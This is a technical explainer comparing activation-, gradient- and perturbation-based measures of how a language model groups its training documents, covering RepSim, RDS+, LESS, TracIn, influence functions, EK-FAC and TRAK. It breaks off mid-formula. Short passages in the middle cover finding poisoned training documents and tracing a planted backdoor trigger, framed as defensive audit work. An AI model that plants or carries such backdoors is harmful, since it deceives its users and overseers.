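# Comparing perturbation-based, gradient-based and activation-based measures of how a model groups its training data

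## What does it mean for a model to treat two documents alike?

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of documents to predict text. Training doesn't record which documents the finished model treats alike. Researchers therefore score pairs of documents by how similarly the trained model responds to them, then use the scores to group the documents. This work is part of training data attribution, the field that traces a model's behaviour back to its training data.

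Measures of how alike a model treats two documents fall into three main families. Activation similarity compares the internal signals that the two documents produce in the model. Gradient similarity compares the changes that training on each document would make to the model. Perturbation-based measures disturb the model or its training data many times and record whether the model's errors on the two documents rise and fall together. These families often disagree, partly because they measure different kinds of similarity.

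### Weights, activations, loss and gradients

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with some of the weights and passes on the result. These intermediate results are called activations. Unlike the weights, they differ from document to document. At each token, the last layer outputs a list of numbers called the final hidden state, which the model uses to compute a probability for every possible next token.

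The loss on a document measures how badly those predictions turned out. At each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and the document's loss is the average over all positions. Take two short documents:

- "The capital of Australia is Canberra."
- "The capital of Australia is Sydney."

Suppose that after the word "is" a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.3. The loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, for the Canberra document and −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, for the Sydney document.

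The gradient of a document's loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases, and training consists of many small steps against the gradient. Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. The more sharply the training loss curves, the less the weights can move before it rises substantially. The Hessian is the table of these second-order rates, with one entry for each pair of weights. It would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers approximate it.

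### From a score to a group

Any pairwise score gives a matrix with one row and one column per document, and there are several ways to group the documents from it. The simplest is to pick one document, the query, and list its nearest neighbours, which are the k documents that score highest against it. Agglomerative clustering starts with each document in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members differ least on average. A third way is to map the documents so that similar ones sit close together. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) computed correlations between 10,000 images, turned each into a distance (one minus the correlation) and passed the distances to UMAP, a program that places points in a few dimensions while keeping near neighbours near.

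Each of these steps involves choices that have nothing to do with the model. Someone has to set k or decide where to stop merging. With some scores, A can be closer to B than B is to A, so someone also has to decide how to get the single number per pair that clustering needs. Before drawing their map, Adam and colleagues removed the links between images with the same label, to keep out spurious correlations. Because of choices like these, a cluster on a map is weaker evidence than the scores behind it. A full matrix of scores also grows quickly with the number of items. 10,000 items give 100 million entries, and 2.2 million documents would give nearly five trillion, so on large collections people usually compute only the rows for a few chosen queries.

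The resulting groups need not follow topics. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, examined nearest neighbours in fine-tuned language models and found refusals of unsafe requests next to examples about the model's knowledge cutoff date. These have no subject in common, but neither involves solving a task. The same grouping appeared with gradients, activations and a separate text-embedding model.

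### Dot product or cosine

Activations and gradients are both vectors, or lists of numbers. The two usual ways to compare vectors are the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle.

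Choosing the dot product or cosine can change which vectors count as neighbours. The vector (2, 1) has a dot product of 5 with itself and 12 with (6, 0), so the dot product ranks (6, 0) as more similar to it than an exact copy. By cosine, it scores 1 with itself and 0.89 with (6, 0). *Universal Hopfield Networks* (2022) reports this failure on colour images, where the raw dot product mostly measured how many high pixel values an image had. With real data, a few long vectors become hubs, which are neighbours of nearly everything. *Instance-Based Neural Dependency Parsing* (2021) studies a system that analyses grammar by looking up similar training items. It found that one training item was among the ten nearest neighbours of 19,407 queries under the dot product, while no item in the comparable cosine system was among the ten nearest for more than 82.

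Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, checked how often the nearest training example belongs to the class that the model predicts for the query. Across their image, text and tabular data sets, it did 70% of the time when they compared gradients by dot product and 99.6% of the time when they used cosine similarity. For last-layer activations, the figures were 58% and 89%.

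One weakness of cosine is that any offset shared by all documents makes them look alike. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but adding 10 to every entry raises it to 0.995. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes the same problem in matching neurons to concepts and recommends subtracting the mean first, which turns cosine into the Pearson correlation.

A document with a longer gradient moves the weights further when the model trains on it, so dividing out the gradient's length loses information about the size of that effect. Dividing it out is still usually better for grouping documents.

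### Representation, influence and shared dependence

The question "Does the model treat these documents alike?" can mean at least three things, and the answer for the Canberra and Sydney documents is different for each meaning.

A model can treat two documents alike by encoding them in the same way. A standard language model processes text from left to right, so the activations for the two documents are identical up to and including the word "is". Any measure that uses only those positions will give the same result for both documents.

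Another is influence, which is whether training on one document would change the loss on the other. A training step on the Sydney document makes "Sydney" more probable after "is". Probabilities sum to one, so most of that increase is taken from "Canberra", and the loss on "Canberra" goes up. The same step lowers the loss on the opening words, which the two documents share. The sign of the total change in loss depends on whether one scores the whole document or only its last word.

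The third meaning is shared dependence, which is whether both documents rely on the same parts of the model. Both presumably rely on weights that hold facts about Australian cities. Damage that erases those facts would raise the loss on both documents, while a disturbance that only shifts probability from one city to the other would raise one loss and lower the other. Shared dependence is therefore measured as an average over many disturbances.

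Researchers who work on one of these questions often say that they are not answering another. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a model that retrieves training text similar to its own output, and they say that they claim similarity, not causation. Adam and colleagues, whose loss kernel measures shared dependence, say that it shows correlation, not causation, and call its relation to activation similarity an open question. For influence, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) warn in *TRAK* that two images can look alike without one having much effect on what the model does with the other.

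Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that a training example's influence depends on the behaviour being measured, the change to the data (removing the example or giving it more weight) and the training that follows (a single step or a full return to the optimum). They tested this on a simple image classifier for which they could compute influence accurately. Ranking training examples by the effect of one gradient step gave almost no correlation with ranking them by the effect of slightly upweighting each example and re-optimising. The two calculations measured different effects, so a better approximation would not have made the rankings agree.

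### Retraining as the reference test

Influence has an advantage over the other two meanings because an experiment can determine it. One can remove a training example, retrain the model from scratch, and measure how the loss on the query changes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure, called leave-one-out retraining, as the classical definition of influence.

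Hardly anyone runs leave-one-out retraining in full, because it needs a separate training run for every example. One modest test bed in *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scaling up attribution, pairs GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, with 233,000 training examples, so it would need 233,000 runs. Even that would not be enough, because the initial weights and the order of the data vary randomly between runs, so two runs on identical data give different models. Removing one example among thousands changes the outcome far less than this randomness does. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", and that seeing the effect takes many repeated runs with and without the example.

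Park and colleagues proposed a cheaper test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which removes many examples at once. It works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, for example 100 subsets that each hold half of it.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the measure gave to the examples in it. The sum is the measure's prediction.
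4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and recorded losses, and average over many queries.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the query is the Canberra document and there are four training documents. A measure scores each training document by how much it should lower the loss on the query. Document A, about Australia's parliament, gets 4; B, the Sydney document, gets −2; C, about the capital of France, gets 1; and D, about growing beans, gets 0. There are six ways to keep two of the four.

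| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Loss after retraining | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A, D | 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 2 |
| A, B | 2 | 3 | 1.9 | 4 |
| C, D | 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 3 |
| B, C | −1 | 5 | 2.4 | 6 |
| B, D | −2 | 6 | 2.2 | 5 |

Rank 1 is the lowest loss. Four of the ranks are off by one, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or 0.89. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Real scores are much lower than in this toy example. In *LoRIF*, the gradient method scored from about 0.14 to 0.39 on GPT-2 small, depending on its settings.

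An accurate measure can still score low because retraining is random. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that this randomness divides the correlation by √(1 + λ/R), where R is the number of training runs per subset and λ is the variance from random training divided by the variance from the choice of subset. (The formula is for the ordinary correlation, which stayed within about 0.02 of the rank version in the paper's tests.) The paper estimates λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier, so a perfect measure would score 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 on a small text collection, λ was 0.39, and a perfect measure would score 0.85 with one run and 0.96 with five. Scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless they are corrected for this noise. The correction also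 reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

The LDS is limited too, because it tests only sums of individual scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that quite different patterns of interaction between examples can produce the same sums. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one may have no effect while removing both has a large effect, and one score per document can't express that. The LDS also measures only average effects. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made results vary far more between runs.

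Even the LDS is impractical to compute for the largest models. *LoRIF* instead uses a tail-patch test, which trains the finished model a little further on the top-ranked examples and measures the effect on the query. On GPT-2 small, this test agreed well with the LDS across gradient methods. RepSim, which measures activation similarity by comparing the final hidden states of the last tokens, was furthest from the trend.

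Representation and shared dependence have no agreed reference test of this kind. Hanawa and colleagues say that no standard test exists for similarity-based explanations, and they offer their class-matching check only as a minimum that a sensible measure should pass. Adam and colleagues compared their groups with a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings, which they call partial ground truth. Such checks show whether the groups make sense to people, but a model could group its data in ways that don't. A poor LDS is evidence that activation similarity doesn't predict the results of retraining well, but activation similarity could still describe the model's representations correctly.

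### Three practical uses

We can also compare these measures by how well they work for the jobs people want them for, such as finding poisoned or harmful documents. A poisoned document is one that somebody planted in the training data to give the model a hidden or harmful behaviour. Researchers can plant their own, so they can know in advance which documents a measure should find.

Another task is finding memorised documents, those on which the model does well only because they were in the training data. This definition is about retraining, since a model retrained without such a document should no longer do well on it.

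The last is finding the sources of a capability, such as arithmetic or translation. The right answer may be thousands of documents, none of which makes a measurable difference when removed on its own.

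## How are documents compared by their activations?

Activation similarity is the cheapest of the three families. It needs the trained model and the documents, but no gradients and no retraining. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the document through the model, which gives one vector per token at every layer.
2. Choose a layer.
3. Reduce the layer's vectors to a single one, by keeping one token position or averaging over several.
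4. Normalise the result, for example by subtracting the average over all documents or dividing by the vector's length.
5. Compare it with other documents' vectors by dot product or cosine.

Steps 2 to 4 leave room for choice, and different choices can give a document different neighbours.

### One vector per document

Write h₁, h₂, …, hₙ for the final hidden states of a document's n tokens. RepSim keeps only the last:

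r = hₙ

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) chose this vector in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* because the last state captures the meaning of the preceding text. *LESS* (2024), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data, used the same vector in a baseline called representation-based data selection (RDS). In a model that reads from left to right, only the last token's state can depend on the whole document. But the model uses that state to predict what comes next, so two documents may score as similar mainly because the model would continue them the same way.

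Mean pooling averages over all positions:

r = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) averaged each document's token states from intermediate layers and compared the averages by cosine similarity. The drawback of averaging is that the third token's state counts as much as the last token's, even though it reflects only the first three tokens.

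RDS+, which Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, is a compromise. It weights each position by how far into the document it comes:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ, where wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + n)

In a four-token document, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. In a long document, the first half of the tokens gets about a quarter of the total weight.

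Suppose that each word and each full stop in the Canberra and Sydney documents is one token, so each document has seven tokens. The first five states are identical in the two documents.

| Method | Share of the weight on identical states |
|---|---|
| RepSim (last token) | 0% |
| RDS+ | 54% |
| Mean pooling | 71% |

Mean pooling therefore pulls this pair together even if the model treats the two city names very differently.

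To choose between the methods, Ivison and colleagues used each one to pick 10,000 training samples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven benchmarks, then fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 7B on the picks. The average benchmark score was 46.4 with the weighted average, 45.8 with the plain average and 45.4 with the last token alone. The choice of text to embed mattered more, with scores of 43.2 for the user's prompt alone and 45.1 for the response alone. Each figure comes from one selection and training run per benchmark, so the half-point gaps between methods are weak evidence. The test also measures how useful the vectors are for picking data, not how faithfully they describe the model's own grouping.

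### Which layer?

Most people use the final layer to compare documents, but the middle layers may be better. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) split single words into several tokens and checked whether the hidden state at the last token matched the model's vector for the whole word. The match was best in the middle layers and then declined, probably because later layers shift towards predicting the next token.

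Li and colleagues (2026) tested whole training examples rather than words. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which had planted wrong answers, and ranked the examples by a score that combined activations with information about the model's errors. They graded the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if all the planted examples come first and about 0.10 here if the order is random. Rankings from middle layers scored above 0.97, while the ranking from the last layer scored 0.32. Plain RepSim doesn't use information about errors, so it might not gain as much from a change of layer.

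A comparison can also use several layers instead of one. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used random matrices to shrink the vectors from several late layers, then joined them end to end. Fine-tuning on data picked this way gave an average benchmark score of 83.3, compared with 82.6 for RDS+.

### Directions that dominate the comparison

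The entries of an activation vector vary greatly in size. A few entries with a high mean and variance can hide differences in all the others when vectors are compared by cosine similarity. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work by Timkey and van Schijndel for this point.

Entries with high variance can dominate cosine similarity even after the mean vector is subtracted. Suppose activations have three independent entries with mean zero, where the first is either 10 or −10 and the other two are either 1 or −1. The cosine similarity of (10, 1, 1) is 0.96 with (10, −1, −1) and −0.96 with (−10, 1, 1), so the first entry mostly determines the score. If we divide each entry by its standard deviation, the scores become −0.33 and 0.33, and (−10, 1, 1) becomes the closer of the two.

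Whitening does the same for vectors whose entries are correlated. It finds the directions along which the activations vary independently and rescales each to a variance of one:

r′ = (r − μ) U Λ^(−1/2)

Here μ is the mean vector, the columns of U are the directions, and Λ contains the variance along each direction. Rescaling also magnifies directions that are mostly noise, so people often drop the ones with the smallest variance.

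Shu and colleagues tested whitening by selecting 70,000 of two million fine-tuning samples for a model with 16 billion weights. Averaged over four benchmarks and five runs, the model scored 83.96 when trained on samples selected with whitened vectors, 82.60 with RDS+ and 82.58 with random selection. In earlier tests by Ivison and colleagues, RDS+ beat random selection by at least four points when picking 10,000 samples for a single benchmark, and by about two points on average when picking hundreds of thousands or more. RDS+ may have gained almost nothing over random selection in Shu and colleagues' test because there was little room for improvement, as training on all two million samples gave only 83.25.

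Shu and colleagues also found that activations are highly redundant. When they replaced every entry of the training samples' vectors with its sign (1 or −1), the method selected almost the same data. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 87.72% with the signs and 87.64% with the full vectors.

Whitening doesn't always improve an audit. A dominant direction might separate code from prose, or English from Chinese, and the model may treat those documents differently. If so, removing the direction hides a real difference.

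### Sparse features and attention patterns

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The dictionary of directions d is the same for every document, and most of the strengths f are zero for any one token. Researchers call the dictionary's entries features, and can often tell what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. To compare two documents, one can take each feature's average or maximum strength over the tokens in each document and compute the cosine similarity between the two lists.

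Comparing feature strengths instead of activations changes which documents count as similar. The dot product of two activations adds up fᵢgⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ) over every pair of features, where f and g are the feature strengths in the two documents and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Different features therefore contribute to the score if their directions overlap. A comparison of feature strengths keeps only the terms fᵢgᵢ, where the same feature is active in both documents. If a model has separate but overlapping features for Australian and French cities, documents about Canberra and Paris can have similar activations while sharing neither of those features. Comparing feature strengths makes it possible to list the features behind a high score, but the result depends on the autoencoder's dictionary and leaves out anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

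Documents can also be compared more abstractly, by their attention patterns. Attention is the step in each layer at which a token's vector takes in a weighted mix of information from other tokens. For every layer, Schoenegger and Roth build a table of how strongly each token draws on each other token. They keep the table's 128 largest singular values, which summarise how many distinct patterns it contains and how strong they are. One value is large and the rest are small if every token draws on the same few tokens, while many values are of similar size if each token draws mainly on itself. The values from all layers together form the document's vector.

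Reordering the rows or columns of a table leaves its singular values unchanged. The comparison therefore ignores which words the model connected, and a recipe could match a contract if information flows through both in a similar way. Length also affects the comparison, since a document of 50 tokens has at most 50 non-zero singular values per layer.

### Whose activations?

Learning how a particular model groups its data requires that model's activations. Many systems instead use an embedding model, a separate network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Its scores would be the same whichever model was being audited, so they contain no information about that model. Schoenegger and Roth therefore treat embedding models as a separate family.

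The difference seems to matter less for picking training data. Ivison and colleagues used eight language models to select data with RDS+ and trained eight models on each selection. The averages ranged only from 60.5 to 63.0, and using the same model for selection and training brought no consistent benefit. They concluded that RDS+ works because it selects generally good samples. RDS+ also takes its vectors before the model trains on the pool, so they can't reflect what the model later learns from it. Its success is therefore poor evidence that activations reveal how a particular model groups its data.

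A separate encoder can carry information about the audited model if trained to do so. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small encoder to reproduce the rankings that a larger model's gradients give. The encoder scores training examples 35 times faster than the gradient method, but it imitates gradient similarity rather than activation similarity.

The retrieval system that Madsen and colleagues built for Steerling-8B, their interpretable language model, mixes the two kinds of vector. It works in three stages:

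1. Steerling reads a passage of its own output, and the system averages the model's internal vectors over the tokens.
2. A small network converts this average from 4,096 numbers to 1,024.
3. The system searches for the nearest of about 11 billion stored vectors, one for each chunk of training text.

The stored vectors come from a separate embedding model, and only the query comes from Steerling. The small network that does the conversion was trained to match the embedding model's vector for the same passage. If it matched perfectly, the results would be the same as with the embedding model alone. The system's neighbours are therefore at best indirect evidence of how Steerling groups its data.

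Madsen and colleagues call the method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". They chose it because influence functions need the inverse of the Hessian, which is infeasible to compute at this scale. When they searched for 1,000 stored chunks, the right chunk was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search engine works, but it doesn't measure whether the retrieved text affected the output.

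### Cost

Each document requires one forward pass, which is a run through the model without computing gradients. By the usual estimate, this takes a third of the computation of a training step on the same text. Ivison and colleagues used 87 hours of H100 GPU time to process 4.8 million samples. They didn't have enough computing power to run *LESS*, which computes gradients at three stages of training, on a pool of 5.8 million.

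The vectors form an index that later queries can reuse. At 4,096 two-byte numbers per document, an index of 4.8 million documents takes up about 39 gigabytes. Each new query requires one more forward pass and a search. If the model trains further, its activations change and the index has to be rebuilt.

### The missing targets

The loss at each position depends on the hidden state there and on the actual next token. Activation similarity compares only the hidden states. It can reflect that a document contains the word "Sydney", since the word changes the states that follow, but not whether the model had assigned it a high probability. A document that the model predicts almost perfectly can therefore have nearly the same vector as one it predicts badly. The problem is starker with an image classifier, because the label isn't part of the input and an image has the same activations whether its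 label is right or wrong.

A derivation by Li and colleagues in their 2026 paper makes clear what is missing. Suppose that a model's output on x is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the activation vector and w a list of weights. Now take a training step that simply raises the output on training example k, whatever the correct answer is. With step size η, the weights become w + ηφ(k), and the output on a query q rises by

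η φ(q) · φ(k)

This is the dot product of the two activations, times a constant. Activation similarity therefore exactly measures influence for a kind of training that ignores the target. In real training, the step depends on the model's error, so an example the model already gets right has little effect, and a wrong label can push the output in the opposite direction.

Li and colleagues checked this on a model with a planted backdoor, a trigger phrase that makes it give wrong answers. They used RepSim to look for the training examples responsible for the wrong answer to a query, then for those responsible for the correct answer to the same query. The results were identical.

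They also tried to fix the score by adding information about how the training example's loss and the behaviour under study each depend on the model's output. On the science questions, this raised the score for finding wrong answers from 0.100, no better than chance, to 0.984. Neither piece of information was enough by itself. The activations evidently contained most of the information needed to find the wrong answers, but plain similarity didn't capture it. For examples whose explanation belonged to a different question, the same fix raised the score only from 0.102 to 0.509.

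## How are documents compared by their gradients?

Unlike activations, gradients reflect how well the model predicted the words that came next, because they are computed from the loss. Every gradient method builds on the effect of a single training step.

### One training step

Write L(A) and L(B) for the losses on documents A and B, g(A) and g(B) for their gradients, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of a step. A plain training step on A moves the weights by −η g(A). If the step is small, the loss on B changes by roughly its own gradient times that movement:

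change in L(B) ≈ −η g(A) · g(B)

A positive dot product means that training on A lowers the loss on B, and a negative one means that it raises it.

Take the last word of the Canberra and Sydney documents. Suppose that the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.6, Sydney 0.3 and everything else 0.1, and that training can adjust only the three raw scores behind these probabilities. The gradient is then the list of probabilities, minus 1 for the word that really came next:

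- Canberra document: (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1)
- Sydney document: (0.6, −0.7, 0.1)

The dot product is −0.24 − 0.21 + 0.01, or −0.44. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that a step on the Sydney document raises the loss on "Canberra" by 0.044. Recomputing the probabilities after the step gives a rise of 0.046.

The approximation also works well in a real network. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared predicted and actual changes in loss for a small classifier of handwritten digits. The correlation was 0.978 over many training steps and 100 test images.

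Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, read the same calculation as a definition of similarity. Suppose we adjust the weights just enough to shift the model's output f on input x by a small amount ε. The output on another input x′ then shifts by ε times

∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) / |∇f(x)|²

where ∇f is the gradient of the output. If this ratio is high, the network can't change its answer on x without also changing its answer on x′, so it barely distinguishes the two. Dividing by both gradients' lengths instead gives cosine similarity, which is symmetric. Charpiat and colleagues used gradients of the output rather than the loss because their labels were noisy. Late in training, the loss gradients mostly reflected label errors that the network couldn't fit, and these point in random directions.

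### TracIn: adding up the steps

A training run has many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Pruthi and colleagues define the influence of a training example as the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used that example. If each step uses one example, these influences add up exactly to the fall in the query's loss over the whole run. Their method, TracIn, replaces each fall with the first-order approximation. Following every step would mean replaying the run, so the practical version uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

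TracIn(A, B) = η₁ g₁(A) · g₁(B) + η₂ g₂(A) · g₂(B) + …

Here gᵢ is the gradient at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate in the stretch of training before it.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent and one pass through the data between checkpoints. The ideal version also trains on a single example at each step, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because real training uses batches. Pruthi and colleagues handle a batch by giving each example credit for its own term in the average gradient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. When Pruthi and colleagues searched for mislabelled images, the 30th checkpoint brought up more deer and frogs, while the 150th brought up more trucks, probably because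 the model learned these classes at different times. Checkpoints from the end of training add little, because the gradients are tiny by then.

TracIn has to compute a gradient, using a backward pass, for every document at every checkpoint. Storing these gradients is a bigger problem. For a model with a billion weights, at two bytes per entry, the gradients of a million documents would fill two petabytes per checkpoint.

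TracIn also credits each copy of a duplicated document for the training steps that used it, whereas leave-one-out retraining can give both copies scores near zero.

### LESS: cosine similarity and the Adam optimiser

Documents with large gradients become hubs under the dot product. Pruthi and colleagues dealt with this by removing misclassified training examples from their results. In language models, document length also causes a problem, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients when the loss is averaged over tokens. *LESS* reports that the dot product therefore strongly favoured short training examples and picked worse fine-tuning data, so the method uses cosine similarity instead.

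LESS also corrects for the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Language models usually train with Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights that usually have large gradients therefore move less than they would in plain gradient descent. LESS replaces the training example's gradient with its Adam update, Γ(A):

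LESS(A, B) = η₁ cos(Γ₁(A), g₁(B)) + η₂ cos(Γ₂(A), g₂(B)) + …

LESS uses the plain gradient only for the query, so swapping documents A and B changes the score. Anyone who wants to cluster documents with LESS has to make the scores symmetric first.

The full procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the data for four passes, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone.
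2. After each pass, compute every example's gradient for the added matrices only and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Score every example against a handful of examples of the target task, and keep the top 5%.

Computing the gradients for about 270,000 examples took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, and the results took up 17.7 gigabytes. Selecting data for a new task then took less than a minute. Averaged over three benchmarks, Llama 2 7B scored 49.3 after training on the selected data and 46.0 after training on a random 5%. Selecting by last-token activations gave 42.8, worse than random. Without the first step, and without the Adam correction that depends on it, the gradient method scored only 46.2. Before a model has begun to learn from a data set, its gradients are evidently poor predictors of what it will learn from that data.

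In one search using a Bengali question-answering example, activation similarity and a word-matching method both retrieved Bengali texts from other tasks. LESS, which compares gradients, retrieved an English example of the same kind of question answering. LESS appears to have grouped these examples by skill, though gradients can also track the format of an answer.

### Influence functions: correcting for curvature

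TracIn and LESS add up the effects of steps. Influence functions estimate where training would end up if one example had slightly more weight. Suppose that training has reached a minimum, so the average gradient is zero. Giving document A extra weight ε adds ε g(A) to the gradient, and the weights move until something cancels it. If they move by Δ, the gradient of the training loss changes by HΔ, where H is the Hessian. The new minimum is where HΔ + ε g(A) = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g(A). The loss on B therefore changes by

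−ε g(B) · H⁻¹ g(A)

This is the one-step formula with the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. The inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions in which the training loss curves sharply, because moving the parameters in those directions would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the data.

Correcting for curvature can change the sign of the similarity between two documents. In a model with two weights, suppose the training loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. If documents A and B have gradients g(A) = (10, 2) and g(B) = (10, −2), their plain dot product is 96, so they look very similar. Dividing each term by its curvature gives 100/100 − 4/1 = −3. The gradients agree only along the first weight, which can hardly move because the curvature is high, so upweighting A in training would raise the loss on B.

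Large models have many directions with almost no curvature, and dividing by a number near zero greatly inflates the score. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every curvature. With λ = 10, the score in the example becomes 100/110 − 4/11, or 0.55, and the documents look similar again. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) show in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that damping multiplies the contribution of a direction with curvature c by c/(c + λ). This nearly removes directions whose curvature is far below λ. Since λ can change the sign of a score, two studies that use influence functions with different values of λ may not be measuring quite the same thing.

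Inverting the Hessian exactly is impractical for a large model, because the time required grows with the cube of the number of weights. Iterative methods avoid building the Hessian, but they often need thousands of steps for one query, and each step takes at least as much computation as computing a gradient.

### Away from a minimum

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Large neural networks have many equally good settings of the weights, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. Where training stops, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, and it is unclear what the formula estimates.

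*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work by Bae and others in replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton approximation, which treats the model's output as a linear function of its weights and never gives negative curvature. The score then estimates what happens if we push the finished model towards document A while penalising any change to its weights or to its outputs on the training data. This is a local adjustment to the existing model, not a new training run, so Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

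In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) propose a target that is easier to test. They take the finished model, train it further with and without one example, and compare the losses on the query. Averaging over many random orderings of the data removes much of the noise. If the extra training is short, a first-order approximation of the training loss gives the gradient dot product, and a second-order approximation gives the influence function plus a correction. Most methods drop this correction because it is zero at a minimum.

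They ran this experiment on four tabular data sets, an image classifier and BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews. For each one, they left out 50 or 100 training examples in turn, with 100 random orderings. The dot product matched the results well at first, but less well as the extra training went on. Influence functions were steadier, but never matched the results as closely as the dot product at its best. Agreement was much lower for images and text than for tables. Cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length, generally did worse than the dot product, as the derivation suggests.

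These scores therefore describe how sensitive the finished model is to a document, not how much the document contributed to making it. Sensitivity is arguably the right quantity for grouping documents, since the groups are meant to show how the model treats them now.

### EK-FAC: a Hessian small enough to invert

Grosse and colleagues computed influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion weights. Before that, the largest had been image models with 300 million. They used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which relies on the structure of gradients inside a layer. At each token, the gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ. Here a is the layer's input activations, and s is the backward signal, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. EK-FAC works as follows:

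1. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own block of the Hessian.
2. Assume that a and s vary independently. The block then splits into two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the backward signals.
3. Find the main directions (eigenvectors) of each small matrix and combine them into directions for the whole block.
4. Measure how large the gradients really are along each combined direction, and use those values as the curvatures instead of the ones implied by step 2.
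5. Add the damping constant and divide.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights. Its exact block would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while EK-FAC stores about 50 million numbers. Step 4 corrects some of the error from step 2, but no later step corrects the error from step 1, so the method ignores interactions between layers. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention weights and used only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's weights.

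The approximation needs fitting only once per model, but the training gradients are too large to store, so they would have to be recomputed for each new query. Computing them for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was to score only the 10,000 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which misses documents related in meaning but not in wording. The other was to compress the gradients of many queries and hold them in memory, so that each training gradient could be compared with all of them before being discarded.

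### Random projection: TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar

Random projection makes gradients short enough to store, so each document needs only one backward pass per checkpoint and later queries can reuse the result. It multiplies a gradient with d entries by a random matrix to get k numbers, where k is far smaller than d. Dot products between the shortened vectors are close to those between the originals, and the error shrinks as k grows.

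Park and colleagues built TRAK on this idea. TRAK treats the model's output as linear in the weights, which turns a classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. Statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of removing an example from a logistic regression. For a single model, it leads to the score

TRAK(A, B) = φ(B) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(A) × (1 − p(A))

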